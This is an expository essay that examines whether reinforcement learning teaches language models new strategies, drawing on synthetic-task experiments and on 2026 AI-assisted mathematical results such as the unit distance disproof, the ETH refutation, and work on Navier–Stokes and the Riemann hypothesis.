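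An experiment on individual tokens also suggests that choosing what to do matters more than carrying it out. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and replaced its preferred next token with its trained version's wherever the two differed. The fully trained model had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%.

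The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution once a few tokens had been chosen for it. But the strategy may lie in those choices, since each one changes what the base model writes next. The resulting solutions were almost twice as long as those it wrote on its own.

### Building moves from smaller steps

It is hard to prove that an ordinary language model lacked a method before reinforcement learning, because its training text is too large to check. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language they call a rewrite grammar. Each of its 20 letters can expand into any one of up to three short strings. Each string belongs to only one letter, so it can always contract back to that letter. In one version, "nd" contracts to "q", "iq" to "s" and "qs" to "a".

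The model first learned from random chains of single expansions and contractions. During reinforcement learning, it then received a long string and earned a reward for writing a correctly formatted chain of steps that ended in the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether each step obeyed the grammar, so the model could in principle have earned it with invalid steps.

One step at a time, "ndiq" becomes "qiq", then "qs", then "a". Two kinds of shortcut are also valid. A macro move combines several steps that depend on one another, such as going from "qiq" straight to "a". A parallel move combines independent steps, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs". The first stage of training included no demonstrations of either kind.

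The team limited each answer to 256 tokens to make shortcuts necessary. The step-by-step solution just fits at level 1, and each level after that needs one more step. Reinforcement learning used only levels 1 to 3, and the test had 16 new problems at each of five levels.

| Level | Steps beyond the limit | Base model's pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% |
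| 4 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. At first it became more reliable at single contractions. Macro moves began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500, and parallel moves became common after that. Most of the macro moves it used at the end had appeared earlier in training. Anyone who had stopped the run at iteration 4,000 would have concluded that reinforcement learning only improved methods the model already had, which gives some support to *ProRL*'s emphasis on long training.

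The team also tried rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules of the grammar. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. In GRPO, the pressure on any feature of an attempt has the same sign as

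(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it)

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The shortcut's rate is 0.5 among successes and 1 among failures, a difference of −0.5, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy both successful attempts in full, including the shortcut in one of them.

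The model's training data before reinforcement learning also mattered. Models whose initial training data contained few runs of consecutive contractions never reliably developed shortcuts, and adding more contractions without arranging them in runs made little difference.

The experiment also worked in a larger model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. They replaced the gthe names of the gates with arbitrary tokens so that the model couldn't just recall textbook logic. They then applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens. Out of 40 test circuits at each of four levels beyond the limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. Every new solution used at least one valid macro move, and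 a program confirmed every step.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the team could check whether the model had learned general operations. In the table, "xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

| Shortcut | Required in training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
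| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third shortcut was new to the model but closely resembles the first two, since all three remove a part of the circuit that has a constant value. The model never used the fourth, which depends on a different idea, so the operations had generalised only to a similar shortcut.

Compressing steps in this way can make a long solution much easier to reach. A solution that needs eight unusual choices in a row, each with a 10% chance, will appear about once in 100 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems has turned those eight choices into four moves, each with a 50% chance, the solution will appear about once in 16 attempts.

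### When training only selects

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Select and Improve* and found no new strategies. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps back to 0 after 10. Arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers, which again kept the model from relying on what it knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

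The team taught the model by example to reason forward through the operations, backward from the result, or in a direction chosen at random. Forward reasoning suits the first type of problem and backward reasoning suits the second. The examples had two to five operations, and the team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine.

| Strategies taught | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
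|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for each problem, then became more accurate at carrying them out. The models that started with only one strategy never developed the other, and their accuracy hardly changed on the type of problem their strategy didn't suit.

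Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested composition with problems that chained together three to five smaller ones. If the model had seen two-part chains in its examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer chains. If it had seen only the separate parts, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve each part. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning.

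A likely explanation is that a complete solution turns up during training in some cases but not in others. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to perform each step from its chance of producing a whole solution within a realistic number of attempts. In experiments with three small models, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because no complete solution ever appeared. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to start the learning. As in the earlier example of a training step with eight attempts, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

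This fits both larger experiments. In the rewrite grammar, 60% of the training problems were at level 1, where the model could succeed without a shortcut. Any shortcut that appeared there could earn a reward, and the model could then use it on harder problems. The chained arithmetic gave the model no such starting point unless the team had supplied two-part examples. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that reinforcement learning adds capability when its problems are difficult but within reach.

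### What "new" means here

Reinforcement learning rewards only attempts that the model itself produced, so in a literal sense it only selects. But the attempts it selects from change as the model learns. After thousands of steps, they come from a model that has been trained on its earlier successes, and it may often produce solutions that the base model would have produced once in a billion attempts. Whether to call that creation or selection is partly a matter of definition. The argument from Go depends on how far a long series of small selections can take the model.

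A pass@1024 of zero doesn't distinguish new strategies from old ones either, since a training run with millions of attempts can pick up methods too rare to appear in 1,024. The rewrite grammar experiment gives stronger evidence because the team controlled everything the model had seen. The model combined steps it knew into moves it had never been shown, then reused them. Qwen3-4B did the same, though the evidence there is somewhat less certain.

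None of those moves would surprise a person. The researchers knew the rules and could list the valid shortcuts themselves, so the experiments don't come close to meeting the tests for a superhuman strategy. But being restricted to combinations of known steps limits a model little in principle. Every proof in Lean combines a small set of accepted rules, even a proof that no mathematician would have found. In practice, what a model can learn depends on whether training can provide a series of intermediate successes, each close enough to the last for the model to reach it by chance.

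These experiments can't show how far along such a path the most capable models are, because the models tested have at most 35 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't release the base versions or the training data, so outsiders can neither run the pass@k comparison on them nor check whether a method was in the data. Scale could favor either new strategies or old ones. A larger base model has learned more steps for reinforcement learning to combine, but it will also have been trained on more methods in full, so more of what looks new after reinforcement learning may have been there before. All of these results also come from tasks with automatic checks, not from open-ended ones.

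## Have AI proofs used methods that mathematicians had not tried?

Outsiders can read the proofs of the best-known AI results in mathematics, trace each idea through the literature and identify the ones that nobody had used before, even though they can't see the models' training data. Mathematicians have done this in detail for two results from spring 2026, one about sets of whole numbers and one about points in the plane. They have had less time to study a third, an algorithm from October that overturned a basic assumption of computer science.

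### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} isn't, because 3 divides 6. Mathematicians give each member a the weight 1/(a log a), using natural logarithms, and add up the weights. The total is about 0.16 for {6, 10, 15} and about 1.64 for the set of all primes, the most any primitive set can reach. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that a primitive set containing only large numbers can't total much more than 1, and that any excess over 1 shrinks to zero as the numbers get larger. The best limit anyone had proved was Jared Duker Lichtman's, about 1.399.

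Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. The model found a correct proof less than a page long, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, then developed the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

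The method starts from a large number and keeps dividing until it reaches 1, as in 12, 4, 2, 1. Every number in such a chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If the divisions are random and the chain passes through each number a with probability at least 1/(a log a), then the weights of a primitive set add up to at most the probability that the chain hits the set, which can't exceed 1. For sets of numbers above x, the team came close enough to this ideal case to prove that the sum is at most 1 plus a constant times 1/log x.

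The proof depends on how the chain chooses its next step. Earlier work, going back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so 12 always led to 4. The new chain chooses at random, using the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), which equals log p when q is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. It moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12 there are three possible steps:

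| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 27.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 44.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 27.9% |

The von Mangoldt function is standard in number theory, and a basic identity guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody seems to have combined the function with chains of divisors before, and Alexeev and colleagues believe the literature had overlooked the method since 1935. The older chain applies equally well to a wider class of sets, for which Lichtman had already found that the conjectured limit fails by a factor of about 1.78. In retrospect, this helps explain why abandoning the older chain helped.

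Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had worked on the problem usually began by translating it into probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro worked directly with the whole numbers. Tao noticed that its argument still implied a link with probability, which the later paper made explicit. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

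The method's later uses are a better guide to its value than these first reactions. With this one change to a chain of divisors, the team proved a second conjecture from 1966, settled a revised version of another that specialists regarded as a master theorem for the area, and shortened Lichtman's proof that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes.

By the tests set out earlier, experts had not used the method. With a hint as short as "divide by a random prime power, weighted by the logarithm of the prime", Lichtman might well have finished the proof in a day. Yet nobody thought of it in 60 years, including people who had spent years on these sums.

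### Unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points on a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get more than n pairs. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and with the best choices the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a positive constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for the best possible arrangement. The best proved upper limit, which grows like n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

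An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. It found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, where ε stays fixed as n grows. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, followed by separate comments from each author. In this version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε is enough to refute the conjecture.

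The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from larger number fields. A number field extends the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of a polynomial equation, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. The construction has three main steps:

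1. Choose number fields of higher and higher degree in which a fixed prime, such as 101, splits into as many factors as the degree allows. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies such fields, and also keeps their integers from spreading out too thinly as the degree rises.
2. Combine the factors in different ways to make many numbers of absolute value exactly 1. Each is a step of length one.
3. View the field's numbers as points in a high-dimensional space, collect those in a bounded region and project them onto the plane. A step of length one from a collected point often lands on another.

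If the degree is 2f, this gives at most Aᶠ points, and each has on average at least Bᶠ others at distance one, where A and B are constants greater than 1. For n points, the average is therefore at least n^(log B/log A), a fixed power of n. Arul Shankar notes in the paper that Erdős had fixed the field and varied the primes, and that the model did the reverse.

Alon and colleagues found precedents for most of the ingredients:

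| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Fields of growing degree whose integers stay fairly dense | Error-correcting codes and sphere packings |
| A fixed prime that splits completely in all of them | Work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who obtained infinitely many such primes |
| Combining prime factors to produce numbers of controlled size | Ellenberg and Venkatesh's study of class groups |
| Letting the degree grow in order to place points in a plane | New in this setting |

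Mathematicians had a good reason to miss the last step, even though it looks natural now. Will Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

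The specialists disagreed about how much originality this took. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the paper's authors would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But she thinks nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since most people believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have needed time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in number fields and a good knowledge of class field theory. Tsimerman warns in the same paper that it is easy to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

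Timothy Gowers, another co-author, suggests making the question more precise with a rough measure of difficulty. If an expert who receives a hint of k bits can complete the proof in time t, the difficulty is about 2ᵏ + t, since the expert could do without the hint by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers would adjust this upwards if the hint is surprising. For this proof, an expert might need the hints "look for a counterexample", then "generalise the grid", then "let the degree grow but keep the primes small". Sawin thought the last hint would help a great deal but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence is fairly short, though he calls this speculation. He thinks an expert would need a much longer sequence to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, a proof that brought several unexpected tools into the subject.

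### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of rules that each mention at most three of them, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables obeys every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

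OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of both algorithms as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows extremely slowly but without limit, so no fixed c satisfies the hypothesis.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms in elementary terms. The algorithm counts all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

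1. For each setting, score every rule 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and multiply the scores. Adding these products over all settings gives the count.
2. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 that shared no rule, the algorithm could count each group separately and multiply the results. That would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard problems don't split like this.
3. Introduce a dial, T, that changes what the rules read. A rule about x₂ might now read (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. At T = 0 nothing has changed, but at T = 1 the rule no longer depends on x₂.
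4. Arrange the changes so that the problem nearly splits into small groups at certain settings of the dial. Each group shares its remaining links with the others only through a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values and counts the groups separately each time.
5. The total is a polynomial in T. Its values and rates of change at those settings determine the whole curve, and the height of the curve at T = 0 is the count for the original problem.

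Their example has two rules, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight possible settings obey both. Replacing x₂ in the second rule with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on x₃, so the two rules share no variables and can be counted separately. Three settings of x₁ and x₂ obey the first rule and one setting of x₃ obeys the second, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total has a slope of −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises it to 5, the correct count.

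Finding the slope takes the most computation, because the problem splits only at exactly T = 1. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer settings of the dial means computing more rates of change. Dias and Lima call the construction that limits all this work at once the technical heart of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm still isn't practical. OpenAI's paper leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, and if that constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every combination of variable values only for problems with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables.

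OpenAI asked three complexity theorists, including Ryan Williams, to verify and study the proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Williams judged that most of its pieces have known origins but that one seems "radically novel". The most likely candidate is the dial, together with the construction that makes a tangled problem split at chosen settings. Dias and Lima's review of earlier work gives precedents for counting with polynomial identities, interpolation and breaking a dense problem into sparse ones, but not for deforming the rules in this way. It is uncertain whether Williams meant this piece, partly because OpenAI's best bound comes from another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

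Misplaced belief explains less here than it does for unit distances. In the slides of a talk called *On the Strong Exponential*, the speaker presents the view that a stronger form of the hypothesis is false, and calls this a minority opinion. The speaker's doubts had led to many ideas that would not have come otherwise. Researchers had also spent decades designing faster algorithms for 3-SAT, although all of them still took exponential time. So at least some people with the right expertise had been working in this direction.

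People understood the method quickly once it was public. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively. These proofs show that people can understand the result, but they are weak evidence that people would soon have found it, because all four researchers knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working algorithm to study.

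### Is it all recombination?

In August 2026, two months before the refutation, Rafi and Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's mathematical results fall into two categories. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others apply known techniques that experts on the problem either didn't know or didn't think to use. They regard choosing the right direction as a form of creativity, but say AI has not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

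The unit distance result is their own example, and nearly every ingredient of the proof has a precedent. They add that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. Wood agrees, at least about a group of experts. However, Tsimerman had the background and failed after a short attempt. Using number theory was also not enough by itself, because the usual way of applying it only reproduces Erdős's bound.

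The primitive-sets proof used nothing from a distant subject, and the people who had worked on the problem knew the von Mangoldt function well. The proof's technique fits the category of those that experts hadn't thought of using, but it then became a general method with several applications. People did much of that development, so it is unclear how much of the method to credit to the model.

The refutation of ETH fits least well. It is a kind of counterexample, since a single fast algorithm is enough to disprove the hypothesis. But finding that algorithm meant designing an elaborate procedure that balances several computational demands, which is very different from checking a long list of candidates. If the dial is as new as Williams's remark suggests, at least one part of the proof is not a recombination of known methods.

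A smaller result closely mixes old and new ideas. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers describes giving the model questions by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The h-fold sumset of a set contains every sum of h of its members, with repeats allowed. Nathanson had asked how large the members must be for sets of k numbers to produce every possible size of sumset. For h = 2, his argument needed numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT replaced the powers of 2 in that argument with a more compact set of a well-known type, so that the largest number grows only like k².

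For larger h, ChatGPT improved on work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Rajagopal had built his sets partly from geometric series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, which have useful coincidences among their sums, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, but whose terms grow exponentially. ChatGPT chose numbers u₁, u₂ and so on whose sums almost never coincide, then included 4u₁, 4u₂ and so on in the set. This kept about half of the useful coincidences, such as u₁ + u₁ + u₁ + u₁ = 4u₁ + 0 + 0 + 0, with far smaller numbers. The bound fell from exponential in k to polynomial.

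Sets like the u's date from 1938 and 1963, and most of the proof follows Rajagopal's own. Yet Rajagopal wrote that, as far as he could tell, the idea of using them this way was "completely original", and that he would have been proud to think of it after a week or two. The model took less than an hour. Gowers considers the result a reasonable but not amazing chapter of a doctoral thesis, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's framework.

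Gowers also points out that much of human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques. All of it does if described in enough detail, so calling a proof a recombination is uninformative unless we know how hard the combination was to find, which Gowers's hint measure tries to capture. A strategy that recombines known techniques can still be superhuman. For example, professionals knew the shoulder hit long before AlphaGo played one on the fifth line.

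Rafi and Schneier's case is stronger on new theory. Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and none of the AI results here involved anything on that scale. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach". The refutation of ETH five months later is a reason to be careful with such statements, although it produced an ingenious algorithm rather than a theory. Most human mathematicians never build a major theory either, so this standard compares AI with the best of them. Theory building is also much harder to train for, because a new framework can be judged only by whether other mathematicians keep finding uses for it, which may take decades.

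## Do the mathematical results come from better strategy or from more search?

A model can prove a theorem by judging early which idea will work, or by trying thousands of ordinary ideas until one does. The finished proof may look the same either way. In August 2026, soon after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, Gowers (2026) tried to work out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* which method the models were using.

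He began by noting that almost all of their most famous results had been counterexamples, single objects that refute a general claim. They included the unit distance result and a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. OpenAI's ten results included a "non-sofic" group, which finite permutations can't approximate, and a proof that certain Ramsey numbers grow faster than exponentially.

Gowers doubts that machines have a special gift for counterexamples, partly because whether a result counts as a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. He thinks few experts were convinced that every group is sofic. He had once worked on the Ramsey problem, in a form that asks how few triangle-free networks can together link every pair among n points. Repeatedly splitting the points in half takes about log₂ n networks, or 20 for a million points, while a pattern based on five sets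 takes about 2 log₅ n, or 18. Gowers had tried to find a way to use even fewer, which turned out to be the right direction, so he had half expected OpenAI's result.

He suspects that the successes all suit two obvious strengths. The models know far more mathematics than any one person, and they work fast enough to fail many times before succeeding. Both strengths help most when the best method is to try many ideas that aren't especially new until one works. Experts' reactions fit this explanation. Many were amazed at first, but after looking closely they decided that a suitable expert with a small hint could have found the same approach.

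### The missing "nose"

Gowers lists eight ways of looking for an example. Testing standard objects one after another, or picking an object at random, relies on knowledge and many attempts. Some of the other methods depend more on judgement. A mathematician may start proving that an unspecified object works and note which properties the proof requires, or may try to prove the opposite and see where the attempt fails. These methods require a sense of whether the approach is getting anywhere. Gowers calls this sense a "nose", and thinks models don't yet have as much of it as good mathematicians.

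Searching more is enough to find a short proof, but finding a long one requires judging which steps to discard. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible continuations. There are then a million possible six-step lines, which 10,000 agents could cover by taking 100 each. There are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step lines, far too many to search. A mathematician who could safely discard eight of the ten continuations at every step would have only about a million of them to consider.

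Part of the evidence is Gowers's own experience of discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro. The model often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, and by the fifth time he found this less encouraging.

He gives two reasons why a model might not develop a sense of which directions are promising by itself. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model that learns from them gets almost no information about how their authors chose a direction. And a system that can try everything has little need to rule out directions early.

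Reinforcement learning partly answers the first point, because a model in training learns from its own failed attempts. But GRPO rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so a solution found after fifty dead ends can receive the same reward as one found directly. That supports Gowers's second point. He suggests changing the reward to penalize exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature.

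### The cap-set test

Gowers would be confident that models had cleared this hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem resembles the card game Set, which has 81 cards. Each card has four features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. The cap-set problem asks how large such a collection can be when each card has n features and there are 3ⁿ cards in total.

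Before 2016, the best proven upper limit was 3ⁿ divided by slightly more than n. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pach then found a new technique for a related problem, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to lower the limit to about 2.756ⁿ. For 1,000 features, ignoring constants, this reduced the limit from about one card in 1,000 to about one in 10³⁷.

Earlier progress had come mainly from Fourier analysis. The new proof used only polynomials, and in a version due to Terence Tao it takes four steps:

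1. Write each card as a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and use arithmetic that wraps back to 0 after 2. Three different cards x, y and z form a set exactly when x + y + z is 0 in every position.
2. Multiply together the factors 1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)², one for each position. The product is 1 if the three cards add up to zero and 0 otherwise. In a collection without sets, it is therefore 1 only when x, y and z are the same card.
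3. A function that is 1 in exactly those cases can't be a sum of fewer simple pieces than there are cards in the collection.
4. The product has degree 2n, so each of its terms has degree at most 2n/3 in at least one of x, y and z. There are few combinations of such low degree, which means that about 2.756ⁿ pieces are enough. The collection can't have more cards than that, up to a constant factor.

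Gowers mentions that in that episode the new bound greatly improved on the old ones, the method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a burst of activity followed as people found out what else it could do. He adds that the right sort of method should be hard to find by accident and should seem natural in hindsight. His test is stricter than asking for a proof of a famous theorem, and it has become more useful since August because models have now proved famous theorems.

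### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks, roughly, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by them must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents constructed a blowup under a smooth outside force. The official rules allow such a force.

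The search was very large. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that about 10,000 agents ran at once, sending 2.7 million messages and producing 130 billion tokens of output, or 13 million tokens per agent. The agents had a solution after 88 hours and spent another 17 translating it into Lean and checking it.

OpenAI also narrowed the search. At first, groups of agents worked on several Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and got a result that OpenAI thought promising. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Its coding tool, Codex, collected useful findings from each group, which went into the other groups' prompts. People therefore chose where to concentrate the effort, which is at least one of the decisions that Gowers would attribute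 to a nose for promising directions.

The origin of the method is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already constructed a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, with substantial help from AI. Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them or had access to them. OpenAI replied that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system, and that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. It also said that it had begun the project after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later traced the rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge. So even if no mathematics leaked, OpenAI had a reason to think that such problems could now be solved.

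Tao (2026) describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's own method as an extension of an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach adds small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies the waves exponentially until they dominate, and then a still finer layer of waves repeats the process. If each round took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed a rough outside force for this, and the new work made the force smooth.

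In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the expected paths. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Specialists already had this strategy, so the AI probably contributed by helping to carry it out, which nobody had managed before.

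The strategy OpenAI's agents used is harder to identify. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the company's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof is enough to settle the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written proof to see how the agents did it may be studying a different argument from the one checked in Lean.

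### An expert and a model on the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike the counterexamples, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes a general statement. The hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the number of primes up to n is close to the number expected if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. If the hypothesis holds, the error is never much more than √n. An AI result from October had already shown that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis places them, which limits the error to about n^(7/8). For primes up to 10⁴⁰, that limit is about 10³⁵, compared with about 10²⁰ under the full hypothesis.

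On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof after working on it with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work, but the timeline in Alpöge's letter covers less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. That timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement about "Stepanov determinants", so an earlier AI result may have supplied part of the starting point.

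Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him, making dozens of suggestions that left him in awe.

He gives one example. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof limits the number of points on a curve by building a function with a zero repeated many times at each point. For instance, an ordinary polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated 50 times at each point, there can be at most 20 points. Mathematicians check for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent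 of differentiation.

Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and in this proof each lift partly substitutes for a repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts to control a sum over the prime powers up to X. For X = 1,000,000, that would be 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asked what else the chain's length could have been.

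Gowers's hint measure helps separate the two reactions. Once someone has decided to chain theta lifts, there may be only a few natural lengths to try, so √X is a short hint. Thinking of a chain whose length grows with X seems a much bigger step. This is the best evidence so far of a model with something like an instinct for promising ideas, but it rests on the account of one participant, who works for the company that made the model. Alpöge also did much of the early pruning himself, and it is unclear how many of Claude's other suggestions failed.

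The proof's length is a poor guide to how original it is. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, followed what happened to it over the next week:

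| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| After trimming by volunteers, 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 477,927 |

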